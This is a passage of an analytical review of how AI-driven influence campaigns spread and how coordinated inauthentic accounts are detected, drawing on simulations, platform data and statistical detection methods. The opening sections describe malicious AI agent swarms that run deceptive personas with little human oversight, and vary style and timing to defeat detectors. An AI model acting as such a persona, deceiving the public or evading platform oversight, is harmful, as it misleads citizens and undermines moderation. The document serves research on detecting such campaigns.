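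### What counts as a swarm?

Descriptions of these campaigns often use the word "swarm" for any large group of AI accounts. Schroeder and colleagues define it more narrowly. In their definition, a malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that:

1. keeps persistent identities and memory;
2. coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content;
3. adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses;
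4. operates with minimal human oversight;
5. can work across several platforms.

The definition doesn't depend on degree, so a swarm could consist of a thousand equally obscure accounts, or it could promote one of its members until that account became famous.

A group of bots can also be large and flat without being a swarm. Fox8 posted ChatGPT's refusals as ordinary tweets, so it was adapting little, if at all, to its readers. The agents in the New York Times investigation were closer to a swarm, since they reportedly worked across four platforms, coordinated their messages and needed little supervision. It is less clear whether they remembered earlier conversations or adapted to what people said.

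Schroeder and colleagues cite evidence for some of the components of a swarm. Language models have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory experiments, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has copied articles across hundreds of domains. Few people visit these sites, which seem intended mainly to get the articles into AI models' training data.

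The swarm is mostly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues expect that one operator could run thousands of personas that divide up the work, find receptive communities and test millions of small variations on a message. They also expect varied writing styles and posting times to defeat detectors that look for identical behaviour. Their article does not measure the network of a working swarm.

Hubs would become more important if one of their forecasts came true. If AI-written posts flood social media, readers and ranking algorithms may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame to select posts. Celebrities and large brands would receive a larger share of attention. An operator would have more reason to use a famous account and less to open another thousand unknown ones.

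### Ten agents in a group of fifty

Simulations let researchers observe every connection in an AI campaign, which they can rarely do on a real platform. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put 50 AI agents, all run by the same language model, on a simulated platform modelled on X. They told 10 of them to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, and half of those 40 agents were sympathetic to the campaign.

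They tested three versions of the campaign, running each one three times for 50 rounds. In one version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan.

| Average result | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared plan |
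|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links among campaign agents that formed | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Posts per cascade | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

Telling the agents who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as letting them plan together. So an operator may not need a central account to instruct the others, at least in a group this small.

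The campaign network was close to flat, which was almost inevitable with so few agents and so many links. Each of the ten agents could have links to at most nine others, and a share of 0.89 means that the average agent had eight, so no agent could be far above the average. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that the group's size limits the differences they could observe.

Their records of the agents' discussions suggest how a larger campaign might become unequal. The agents repeatedly recommended promoting posts that were already doing well, and one of them named two accounts with high engagement for the others to repost. In a group of a thousand, this rule could turn a small early lead into a large one, because every repost would attract more reposts, and a hub could form without anyone choosing it.

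### A thousand operators among ten thousand civilians

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated a campaign about the same size as the Malaysian platform, with 1,000 campaign accounts and 10,000 simulated civilians. A manager agent sent the campaign accounts private guidance, and the campaign went through ten phases, from studying the audience to evaluating the results. The researchers ran two designs 13 times each and paired every run with one that had the same civilians but no campaign.

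They measured attitudes on a scale from 0 to 10. In the first design, trust in Russia rose by 0.130 points more with the campaign than without it, and support for eating insects by 0.132 points more. In the second, trust in public institutions fell by 0.336 points more with the campaign. Roughly half of the civilians had an interaction involving a campaign account. A larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts tested only whether the software could handle that many.

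These changes in attitude depend on a formula that the researchers chose. When a civilian saw a post, a language model judged whether it was relevant, which side it took and how persuasive it was. The simulation then multiplied several numbers, including the post's persuasiveness, the civilian's trust in its source and a discount for having seen the same post before, and changed the civilian's attitude by the result. The formula doesn't include the source's follower count, though that can affect how many people see a post. Hearing a claim from three accounts has no extra effect beyond that of the separate exposures, so the simulation leaves out the thresholds of complex contagion. Many small accounts can therefore change attitudes in this simulation because the effects of their posts add up.

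The campaign was also very large relative to its network. It made up one in eleven accounts, and the campaign in Orlando and colleagues' simulation made up one in five. On Bluesky, which has 36.4 million users, one in eleven would be about 3.3 million accounts. A campaign with such a large share of the accounts can reach people directly and has less need for a hub.

Olejnik and colleagues reported reach for the campaign accounts as a group, which doesn't show whether the accounts contributed equally or a few produced most of the reach. They also state that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

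### Hubs among AI agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, provides better data on connections. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that interactions started and received both had heavy-tailed distributions, with a small number of agents starting an exceptionally large number of interactions and attention concentrated on a limited set of recipients. The best-connected agents tended to interact with less connected ones, as H does in the ten-account example.

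These hubs may not last. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) covers the site from its launch to 8 February 2026, including 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments. It ranked agents with PageRank, a score similar to eigenvector centrality, and found none that remained dominant over time. This is compatible with a heavy-tailed distribution if different agents attract the attention on different days, in which case an analyst's ranking might change from one day to the next.

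*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) also found heavy-tailed distributions on Moltbook, but in the number of comments per post and the size of communities. Those figures don't measure how unequal the agents were, because an obscure agent can write one very popular post. After the first few weeks, the number of new agents arriving fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level, so measurements from the launch may not describe the later network.

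Moltbook is weak evidence about the shape of an influence campaign's network. Its agents have many different owners and no common goal, and they mostly respond to each other, whereas a campaign needs people's attention. But Moltbook does show that a network doesn't become flat just because AI runs the accounts. Fox8's accounts probably had similar follower counts because of how their operator set them up, not because ChatGPT wrote their posts. An operator who lets agents choose whom to follow and repost could end up with hubs without planning any.

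## Which accounts produce a campaign's reach?

A campaign can get most of its views through one account even when its accounts look much alike. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an example from Operation Fish Food, OpenAI's name for a group of ChatGPT users linked to the Russian network Rybar. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users had ChatGPT write batches of short English comments, and accounts on X and Telegram with no declared connection to Rybar posted them word for word.

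A single prompt produced seven posts for X. OpenAI found six of them, each on a different account, and published figures for the most and least viewed.

| Post | Views | Account's followers | Views per 100 followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most viewed | Over 150,000 | Over 600,000 | About 25 |
| Least viewed | 57 | 827 | About 7 |

OpenAI inferred that how many people saw each post probably depended more on follower counts than on AI having written it. The batch does show that posts written together for the same purpose can reach a large audience or almost nobody. The most viewed post got about 2,600 times as many views as the least viewed.

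However, nobody assigned the six posts to accounts at random, and their wording differed, so the largest account may also have had the best post or the best timing. Follower count doesn't fully explain the gap, since the larger account had about 725 times as many followers but 2,600 times as many views. To separate the effect of account size from those of wording and timing, a researcher would have to give the same posts at random to many accounts of each size. Because ChatGPT wrote all six posts, comparing them also can't show whether AI-written posts do better or worse than human ones.

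It is also unclear who ran the largest account, which had 600,000 followers. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the texts got from ChatGPT to the accounts that posted them. The campaign's operators may have controlled the largest account, or it may have belonged to an outsider who posted the text for money or out of sympathy. If it belonged to an outsider, the campaign's main source of reach would be an account that an investigator might not count as a member.

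Campaigns without an established audience did worse. One that attacked Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, posted on X, YouTube, Pixiv and Blogspot. No video on one of its YouTube channels had more than four views, and its most viewed image on Pixiv had 108. An operator reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so a lack of followers wasn't its only problem. The fake "International Burke Institute" used the names of real experts, but its posts also had little reach, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

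### A few accounts earn most of the reposts

Larger samples also show reach concentrated in a few accounts, although they cover unreliable news in general rather than particular campaigns. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2022) used a 10 per cent sample of public tweets from January to October 2020 and kept the 2.4 million that linked to any of 738 sources that fact-checkers considered unreliable.

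They used the first two months to rank the 47,012 accounts that had posted such links, and the next eight to see which accounts got the reposts. One ranking used follower counts, and another used the number of reposts that an account's unreliable links had already received. A third used the h-index, a score that scientists use to compare their publication records. An account has an h-index of 20 if it has posted at least 20 unreliable links that each received at least 20 reposts. A single viral post gives an h-index of only 1, so an account needs many widely reposted links to score high.

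| Ranking in January and February | Share of reposts earned by the top ten, March to October |
|---|---|
| Followers | Almost none |
| Reposts received | 34.3% |
| h-index | 34.6% |
| Best possible ranking, with hindsight | 38.1% |

The top 1,000 accounts by either of the two successful rankings earned between 73 and 78 per cent of the reposts. The top ten averaged about 3.4 per cent each, roughly eighty times the average for the next 990.

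Ranking by followers probably failed because the most followed accounts rarely posted unreliable links. Among the 250 accounts that did best on the other two rankings, those with more followers tended to earn more reposts, with a rank correlation of 0.42. So a large audience helps an account that regularly posts unreliable links, but an analyst who sorts by audience size alone will mostly find accounts that don't. Ranking by past reposts worked well here, and it is also a form of hub-based detection because it uses an account's degree in the repost network.

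Twitter had suspended 111 of these 250 accounts by the time DeVerna and colleagues looked at them. Those still active included political pundits, unreliable news outlets, the official accounts of both main US parties and a group of minor influencers with a median of about 14,000 followers. Unreliable sources made up only 3 to 7 per cent of the links a typical active account shared. These accounts produced much of the reach of unreliable news, but the analysis does not show that they worked together.

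Because Twitter's data hide intermediaries, the figures also give no credit to an account that brings someone else's obscure post to a wide audience.

### Posting a lot and reaching many people

Some studies measure how much accounts post instead of how far their posts travel. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) examined 24.7 million tweets and 2.5 million images about the 2024 US election. About 3 per cent of the accounts that shared AI-written texts were responsible for 80 per cent of those texts. AI-generated images were ten times more common, and 10 per cent of the accounts that shared them were responsible for 80 per cent of those images. The heaviest sharers were more likely than others to be bots.

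DeVerna and colleagues also ranked accounts by how likely they were to be bots, and that ranking did worst. Even its top 2,000 accounts had received only a minority of the later reposts. This finding and the results from 2020 can both be true, because a bot that posts a thousand images that nobody reposts is one of the largest sharers but has almost no reach, while a senator may get five thousand reposts from one image. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that bots seldom originate successful posts and may instead repost material to get the attention of someone with many followers.

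Counting posts can show which accounts post the most AI-generated images on a platform, but it is a poor guide to what people saw.

### A few people can see most of a campaign

Exposure can also be concentrated among a small share of the users who see a campaign. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that employed people to run false accounts, tried to influence American Twitter users. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to its content. The average user in that 1 per cent therefore saw about 230 times as much of it as the average user outside.

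This figure doesn't show whether the content came from a few of the agency's accounts or equally from all of them. If a hundred accounts have the same thousand followers and each supplies 1 per cent of the exposure, there is no hub, but the same thousand people receive everything. If one celebrity shows a single post to a hundred thousand people, one account supplies all the exposure, but each person sees the post once.

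Both campaigns produce 100,000 views if each small account also posts once and all its followers see the post. But the first gives each person a hundred apparent sources, which could matter a great deal if people wait for several before they respond. The second reaches a hundred times as many people, with one source each. Neither the total number of views nor a list of the campaign's top accounts shows this difference.

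The 2016 operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, though Schroeder and colleagues note that it also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust. If the people who saw most of the content already agreed with it, it could do little to change their minds.

### A simulation of targeting hubs

An operator with many small accounts can aim them at ordinary users or try to get influential people to follow and repost them. Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019), in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, compared the two strategies in a simulated network with hubs and clusters of friends. The network works as follows:

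1. At each step, one account either posts something new or reposts something from its feed.
2. When it reposts, it is more likely to choose a post that seems appealing.
3. The post goes to the top of its followers' feeds. Feeds hold a limited number of posts, so older ones drop out.
4. Human users' posts are as good as they seem, while the bots' posts have no value but can be just as appealing or more so.

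The average quality of posts circulating among human users, the measure of harm, fell abruptly once the chance that a given person followed a given bot reached about 1 per cent.

In the first version, bots attracted followers at random. In the second, people with more followers were more likely to follow the bots. Targeting hubs did slightly more harm than random infiltration below the 1 per cent threshold, but less harm above it. Once the hubs' feeds had filled up with worthless posts, additional bots could hardly make them worse, while many less popular users followed few bots and still saw good posts.

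This is another case of overlap, like the ten random seeds on Facebook that beat eleven central ones. The result also depends partly on the measure, since the average gives a hub's feed the same weight as any other. An operator who wants one story to spread quickly might still prefer the hubs.

The threshold is also much harder to reach on a real platform. In a network of 10,000 people, it corresponds to about 100 followers per bot. With Bluesky's 36.4 million users, it would be 364,000 followers per bot, whereas the fox8 bots had 74 on average. The effect probably depends on how much of each feed comes from bots, so a larger number of bots might do the same damage with fewer followers each. Still, a campaign like fox8 is almost certainly below the threshold, where hubs help a little.

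### Coordinated accounts in the 2019 UK election

Di Marco and colleagues tested whether real coordinated accounts were well placed to spread posts. They began with tweets about the 2019 UK general election. They treated each tweet and its reposts as a tree, with the author at the top and each reposter directly below the account they probably got the tweet from. They measured the coordinated accounts' influence by counting the other accounts directly below them, then compared this count with the highest that a group of the same size could have achieved anywhere in the tree.

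There are about 10^23 ways to place ten accounts in a tree of a thousand, so nobody can try them all. Di Marco and colleagues found a method that gives the exact answer quickly by working from the bottom of the tree:

1. For each account, consider only the branch below it, and every possible number of coordinated accounts in that branch, up to the total available.
2. For each number, record the best influence possible if the account at the top of the branch is coordinated, and the best possible if it isn't.
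3. To get these values for an account with several branches below it, try the different ways of dividing the coordinated accounts among the branches and keep the best. If the account is coordinated, add one for each account directly below it that isn't.
4. At the top of the tree, take the larger of the two values for the full number of coordinated accounts.

The analysis covered 4,116 cascades that had at least 15 accounts and at least one coordinated account. In some small cascades, the coordinated accounts had close to the maximum possible influence. In larger cascades with more coordinated accounts, they typically had about 10 per cent of the maximum.

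However, in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2022) built these cascades only from tweets by uncoordinated accounts. A coordinated account could therefore never be at the top of the tree, the most valuable position, even though the best possible arrangement may put one there.

This can make a large difference. Suppose 900 people repost a tweet directly from its author, and ten of those reposters each have another ten people below them. A campaign with ten accounts has the most influence, 100, if its accounts are those ten reposters. The benchmark puts one account at the top and nine among the ten reposters, for an influence of 981. Ten perfectly placed accounts would therefore score about 10 per cent, the same as in the large cascades.

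Real cascades may be deeper than this one, which would reduce the problem. But Cinelli and colleagues report that non-coordinated reposters were on average 1.56 steps from the author, so at least 44 per cent of them must have been one step away. The author's position was clearly valuable, and a fairer benchmark would exclude it. Until someone makes that comparison, the 10 per cent figure is weak evidence that the accounts were badly placed.

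### Early reposts and indirect influence

In the same cascades, coordinated accounts seem to have had a modest advantage over other reposters. Cinelli and colleagues classed 1,192 of the 205,277 reposters as coordinated because their reposts were unusually similar. Some of these coordinated accounts may have belonged to genuine activists.

| Average per account | Coordinated | Other reposters |
|---|---|---|
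| Steps from the author | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Minutes before reposting | 259 | 354 |
| Reposters directly below | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Coordinated accounts made up a larger share of small cascades than of large ones. Cinelli and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that these accounts help a tweet start spreading, while a large cascade's later growth depends on other accounts. But ten accounts are a smaller share of a cascade of a thousand than of a cascade of fifty, however much they contributed to its spread.

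A coordinated account can influence many more accounts indirectly than directly. Suppose a celebrity reposts a coordinated account's post, and 500 other accounts then repost it from the celebrity. Di Marco and colleagues' measure counts only the celebrity, while Cinelli and colleagues also count everyone further down, for a total of 501. In one of Cinelli and colleagues' cascades, which had 911 accounts, 82 per cent of the non-coordinated accounts were somewhere below one of the 108 coordinated ones. However, results varied widely between cascades, and they found no sign of an effective strategy for placing the coordinated accounts.

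Di Marco, Brunetti and colleagues (2024) had judged these campaigns more harshly in an earlier analysis, *Post-hoc Evaluation of Nodes Influence in Information Cascades*. They concluded that the campaigns had too few coordinated accounts and placed them badly. They calculated that in randomly generated trees, about 30 per cent of all accounts had to be coordinated to achieve the greatest possible influence. In the largest real cascades, only about 1 per cent were. They also compared the real placements with placements of the same number of accounts chosen by a greedy method or at random, and the real results were much closer to the random ones.

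Yet the 2024 paper also reports that influence in the largest trees was about 10 per cent of the number of accounts. If coordinated accounts were 1 per cent of a tree and had 10 per cent of its accounts directly below them, each had about ten on average, while the average account in any tree has slightly less than one. These figures are rough and may not come from exactly the same cascades, but they suggest that a few coordinated accounts in large cascades were unusually influential for their number, even if the group as a whole was far from the theoretical best.

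### State-backed campaigns in repost networks

Di Marco and colleagues got quite different results when they studied campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states, this time using repost networks, which combine many cascades. They made the campaign's accounts the seeds in an independent cascade model, in which each attempt to activate another account had a 30 per cent chance of success, and ran the model 20 times. They repeated this with an equal number of randomly chosen accounts and with the accounts that had the highest k-shell scores.

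Sixteen networks had at least 500 accounts, enough for the main comparison. The campaign accounts usually spread messages further than random accounts, and often about as far as the accounts with the highest k-shell scores.

| Campaign | Accounts in network | Campaign accounts | Spread compared with top k-shell accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran (5 networks) | 930 to 7,355 | 34 to 269 | Greater in most |
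| Ecuador | 5,875 | 304 | Greater |
| Cuba | 11,512 | 422 | Greater |
| Russia (4 networks) | 4,291 to 10,141 | 7 to 1,354 | Generally smaller |
| China | 11,765 | 150 | Smaller |
| Thailand | 549 | 84 | Smaller |

The pattern was similar for success rates from 10 to 90 per cent. The number of campaign accounts did not explain the pattern, since its correlation with relative performance was only 0.14.

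To check whether the difference from the UK results came from using two different methods, Di Marco and colleagues also built trees from the repost networks, starting each tree from the account that could reach the most others. Except in some very small trees, the campaign accounts mostly had close to the maximum possible influence. The researchers concluded that the two methods agree, and that the UK campaign may have been ineffective or the method for identifying its accounts unreliable. Another possible explanation for the difference is that a campaign account could be at the top of these new trees, which was impossible in the UK cascades.

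### How much do the state-backed results show?

The top k-shell accounts are a fairly weak baseline because they tend to be close together in the network and reach the same people. A campaign could reach more people than they do just by having its accounts spread out, even if those accounts weren't especially well placed. A comparison with the greedy method, or with a degree ranking that adjusts for the seeds already chosen, would be more informative.

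The data are also biased towards the campaigns' accounts. The networks contain only those accounts and a control group of users who posted with the same hashtags at about the same time. Suppose a campaign account has 50 reposters who all used the campaign's hashtag, so the data include all of them. A celebrity in the same network may have 50,000 reposters, of whom only 20 used it. The campaign account then looks better connected than the celebrity, even though its real position on Twitter could be marginal.

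Another problem is that a repost network records past success. An account that many people reposted has many connections along which the simulated message can spread. The simulation may therefore show that frequently reposted accounts would be good at getting reposts, without showing how they got their earlier ones. Di Marco and colleagues accordingly describe their results as estimates of potential, not as a reconstruction of what happened.

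Comparisons between countries need particular care because seeds count as active from the start. If a campaign makes up much of its network, it is guaranteed a large spread, and so is any other set of the same size. In the United Arab Emirates network, 2,148 of the 5,875 accounts belonged to the campaign. Any set of that size activates at least 37 per cent of the network, so the campaign's spread could be at most 2.7 times that of the k-shell accounts. One of the Russian networks had just seven campaign accounts among 10,141, so the difference there could be far larger.

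None of these campaigns is known to have been run by AI. They show that the accounts in a covert campaign can be central in the repost network around its subject, in which case hub-based detection could find them. It doesn't follow that a thousand accounts newly created by software would also be central.

### What would have happened without the account?

Reposts and positions in a network show who passed on a message. An analyst who wants to know whether an account increased a campaign's reach also needs to estimate how far the message would have spread without it.

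Suppose a claim is already circulating widely when a famous account reposts it and receives 10,000 reposts. If 9,000 of those people would have reposted it from someone else anyway, the famous account caused only 1,000 reposts. If the famous account found the claim through an obscure account and would otherwise have missed it, the obscure account also caused those 1,000, even though it received only one repost itself. A ranking by degree puts the famous account at the top and the obscure one near the bottom, although the extra reposts depended on both.

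Bovet and Makse (2019), in *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, collected 171 million tweets from the five months before the election, including 30 million with links to news outlets. They identified the most influential spreaders of each kind of news, then used causal modelling to compare these spreaders' activity with that of the candidates' supporters and infer who influenced whom. The top spreaders of traditional centrist and left-leaning news largely influenced the activity of Clinton supporters. With fake news, the activity of Trump supporters influenced the top spreaders instead.

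If this is right, the accounts at the top of the fake news ranking were partly following their audience, so finding them would not by itself identify the source of the demand. But causes are hard to establish from observed activity alone. If a televised debate prompts both groups to post, the group that reacts faster can seem to influence the other.

A distinctive story makes the effect of a whole campaign easier to measure. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University about one such measurement. Warren, Linvill and their co-authors studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and uses influencers to introduce them to receptive communities. They followed 11 stories claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his family had made extravagant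 purchases, including a yacht, a villa in Egypt and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery.

Before the jewellery story appeared, nobody mentioned Cartier in connection with Zelenskyy. The researchers could therefore count the posts on X that mentioned his name and see how the share that also contained "Cartier" changed when the story came out. They didn't have to collect every post, because they needed only the counts and a sample to check for errors. On average, about 8 per cent of posts about Zelenskyy in the following week were about the new story.

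This is stronger evidence of an effect than a high centrality score, because the share beforehand was close to zero. But the stories were well documented, so they may have been more successful than a typical fabrication, and a keyword count can include people who mock or correct the story. The count also measures the campaign as a whole, so it doesn't show which influencers were responsible or whether the stories would have spread without them.

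An 8 per cent share of the conversation also doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind. Linvill argues that the campaign mainly aims to change what people talk about, which can affect what politicians think the public believes. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, a broader review of AI in influence campaigns, that it is still uncertain whether such campaigns influence public opinion.

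### Feeds that go beyond followers

Most of these measurements assume that posts travel from an account to its followers. Recommendation feeds also show people posts from accounts they don't follow, so an account with few followers can reach a large audience.

If a thousand accounts with 50 followers each post once, they can reach at most 50,000 people through followers alone. If the platform also shows one post in a hundred to 20,000 people who don't follow the account, those ten posts add 200,000 views. About four-fifths of the campaign's reach then comes from 1 per cent of its accounts, as it might in a campaign with a hub. But the platform may pick posts from ten different accounts the next day, so a ranking based on last month's reposts would be little help in finding them.

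A recommendation feed could just as well favour large accounts. If it promotes posts that quickly attract likes, an account with 600,000 followers has far more people who can like its posts. In the Fish Food figures, both posts had fewer views than their accounts had followers, so all the views could have come from followers. Some or most could also have come from recommendations, and only X could tell how many did.

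Operators can also pay to reach people who don't follow them, and those who buy advertisements or artificial views don't need a popular account. OpenAI found that targeted social media advertisements seemed to be a main source of engagement for a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men.

Recommendations also make it harder to reconstruct how a post spread. Cinelli and colleagues assumed that people repost from someone they follow. Even in 2019, some reposters followed nobody who had shared the tweet before them, and probably found it through Twitter's search or its list of trending topics. The method leaves these people unconnected to the tree of reposts. The more often people find posts through recommendations, the more of a campaign's reach this kind of analysis will miss.

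Schroeder and colleagues suggest that AI could nevertheless make famous accounts more important, if a flood of AI-written posts drives attention back to them. But in Lou and colleagues' simulation, when accounts posted more new material and reposted less, it mattered less whether the bots targeted hubs, because reposts by influential people made up a smaller part of what everyone saw.

The two disagree because the simulated users choose posts by their appeal and ignore who wrote them. Real users often look at the author, especially when they don't know what else to trust, so the simulation probably understates how much fame helps in a flooded feed. But Schroeder and colleagues also expect some people to retreat from public platforms into private groups. There, a persona that members have known for months may be more persuasive than a celebrity, and outside analysts can't observe its connections.

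## What finds a campaign in which no account stands out?

If each account in a campaign reaches only a few people, ranking accounts by followers or reposts won't separate them from millions of ordinary users. A similarity network, which links accounts that behave too much alike, may still reveal them, because accounts run by the same operator often post the same links, images or slogans.

### From shared traces to groups

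The full method of Pacheco and colleagues has seven steps:

1. Choose a trace that the campaign probably repeats, such as shared links or images, hashtags in a certain order, or posting times.
2. Leave out accounts with too few traces to compare.
3. List which accounts left which traces.
4. Give rare traces more weight than common ones.
5. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is.
6. Keep only the links between pairs that are too similar for coincidence to be a likely explanation.
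7. Extract the clusters. Two accounts belong to the same cluster if a chain of the remaining links joins them.

Step 4 often weights a trace by the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that left it. Among 1,000 accounts, a web link that 200 shared has a weight of ln 5, or 1.6, while one that five shared has a weight of ln 200, or 5.3. Step 5 often uses cosine similarity, which multiplies the two accounts' weights for each trace they have in common, adds up the products and adjusts for how much each account posted.

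For example, suppose two accounts each shared ten of the common web links and ten of the rare ones. If the only links both accounts shared are five common ones, their similarity is 0.04. If they are five rare ones, it is 0.46. Without weights, it would be 0.25 in both cases.

Pacheco and colleagues tried several traces on Twitter data:

| Trace and subject | What they kept | What they found |
|---|---|---|
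| Images about the Hong Kong protests | Accounts with at least five image tweets, top 1% of links | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
| Hashtag sequences before the 2018 US midterms | Accounts with at least five tweets and five hashtags in a day | 1,809 accounts in 617 daily groups |
| Reposts about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer group | Accounts with at least ten reposts, top 0.5% of links | Clusters for and against the group |
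| Timing of posts about cryptocurrencies | Accounts with at least eight posts, top 0.5% of links | Groups talking up coins, and much unrelated spam |

They had no list of the true campaign accounts, so they checked clusters by hand. They recommend that anyone using the method do the same.

### How much overlap is too much?

Step 6 depends on how much two unconnected accounts would overlap by chance. Suppose there are 10,000 web links, all equally likely to be shared, and two accounts each share 20 of them. Each of the first account's links has a 20 in 10,000 chance of also being shared by the second, so the expected overlap is 20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04 links.

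The chance of five or more overlaps is about 0.04⁵ / 5!, or a little under one in a billion. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so we would expect about 0.0004 such pairs by chance. These estimates treat each overlap as an independent rare event. An exact count, in which no account shares the same link twice, gives figures about a third as large. Either way, finding even one such pair would be strong evidence that something connects the two accounts.

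The result changes if some links are more popular than others. Suppose that each account shares ten links from a popular set of 50 and ten from the other 9,950. The expected overlap between two accounts rises from 0.04 to about 2, and the chance of five or more overlaps rises to about 1.9 per cent. Among 1,000 accounts that act independently, about 9,400 pairs would pass the test. An analyst who assumed that all links were equally popular would expect no such pairs and might conclude that there was a huge campaign.

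Weighting rare links more heavily reduces this problem, but a rare link can also have an innocent explanation, such as two people belonging to the same small club or reading the same local newspaper. Pacheco and colleagues add that the share buttons on news websites produce identical messages from strangers.

### Real activists look coordinated because they are

Even a test that perfectly ruled out chance couldn't tell a false campaign from a real one. The largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found from hashtag sequences on one day had 404 accounts, all of which had used an app that tweeted at President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. Their posts were coordinated, but that doesn't mean the account holders were fake.

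Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) found the same thing on a larger scale in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*. They gave each account a coordination score instead of sorting accounts into coordinated and uncoordinated. To calculate the scores, they removed links from the similarity network, weakest first, and recorded how long each community held together. The big Labour and Conservative communities were mostly loose, with a tightly coordinated core. Some of the most tightly coordinated communities were small groups of activists, including people protesting against a tax known as the loan charge. Another small group campaigned for women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age rose.

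The coordination score was also largely unrelated to how automated an account seemed or whether Twitter had suspended it. Nizzoli and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vargas, Emami and Traynor, which found that such network measures could not distinguish authentic from inauthentic coordination in realistic conditions. An investigator who finds a cluster must therefore still find out who runs it, for example from registration records, false profile photos or leaked documents.

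### Testing each pair against chance

Pacheco and colleagues suggested replacing fixed cut-offs, such as the top 1 per cent of links, with a statistical test. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) developed such a test for timing in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*. For each item that two accounts both acted on, they measure the average gap between one account's action and the other's next one. They then redraw the timestamps at random 100 times and count how often the random gap is as short as the real one. The resulting p-value is small if the two accounts acted closer together in time than chance would explain. They combine the p-values for all the items the pair had in common.

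The result depends on how they draw the random times. Suppose two accounts post the same news story three minutes apart:

- If the random times can fall anywhere in the period of the study, three minutes looks very suspicious.
- If they follow each account's usual hours, it looks less suspicious, because both accounts may simply be active at breakfast.
- If they come from the times at which anyone posted that story, it may look normal, since half the people who shared the story could have done so within ten minutes of its appearance.

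Iannucci and colleagues tried four such models of chance on 26 known operations and seven types of action. For most types of action, the choice of model changed whether the theory predicted that an operation could be detected. Their method matched the known membership more closely than earlier results had, although the evaluations weren't exactly equivalent.

They also calculated how strong the signal has to be before anyone can detect a group of k coordinated accounts among n. They define the signal, μ, as the average of −ln p over the pairs in the group, minus 1, so that it is 0 for pairs that match only by chance. Below roughly the following value, no test is reliable, however much computing power the analyst has:

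μ = the smaller of √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) and √2 × n / k²

The table applies this to 10,000 accounts. The third column expresses the minimum signal as the median p-value of a pair in the group, which would be 0.5 by chance. The last column gives the signal needed for a quick test that adds up the scores of all pairs.

| Coordinated accounts | Minimum signal | Typical p-value at that signal | Signal needed by the quick test |
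|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.21 | 157 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.495 | 0.014 |

In theory, large campaigns are by far the easiest to detect. An operator who replaces one hub with a thousand small accounts also creates 499,500 pairs of accounts that may reveal the campaign. But detecting the group of 100 at the minimum signal strength could require checking every possible group of that size, of which there are more than 10²⁴¹. Faster methods need a stronger signal, though some do better than the quick test in the table.

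The figure for 1,000 accounts is too optimistic for practical use, because it holds only if the model of chance is exactly right and the pairs are independent. The difference between a typical p-value of 0.495 and one of 0.5 is so small that a slight error in the model could produce it or hide it. Detecting a campaign is also easier than identifying the accounts that belong to it.

Combining several types of behaviour makes such a campaign easier to find. Iannucci and colleagues showed that M independent types with equally strong signals lower the minimum for detection by a factor of √M, so four types halve it.

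### Centrality in the similarity network

Hub-based detection can work again in a similarity network, which links accounts that resemble each other. A campaign's accounts are similar, so they can all be central in this network even if none of them is popular.

Luceri and colleagues tested this on campaigns that Twitter had attributed to six countries or pairs of countries. They built five similarity networks, based on shared reposts, shared URLs, hashtag sequences, similar text and rapid reposting. They merged these into one network, linking two accounts if they were linked in any of the five, and ranked the accounts by eigenvector centrality. Earlier methods kept only the strongest links and flagged every account that still had one.

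The table compares the methods by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen campaign account scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Strongest links, with the cut-offs from earlier work | 0.47 to 0.61, depending on the trace |
| Strongest links, with the best cut-offs | 0.52 to 0.72, depending on the trace |
| Eigenvector centrality in the merged network | 0.83 |
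| Classifier trained on known campaign accounts | 0.94 |

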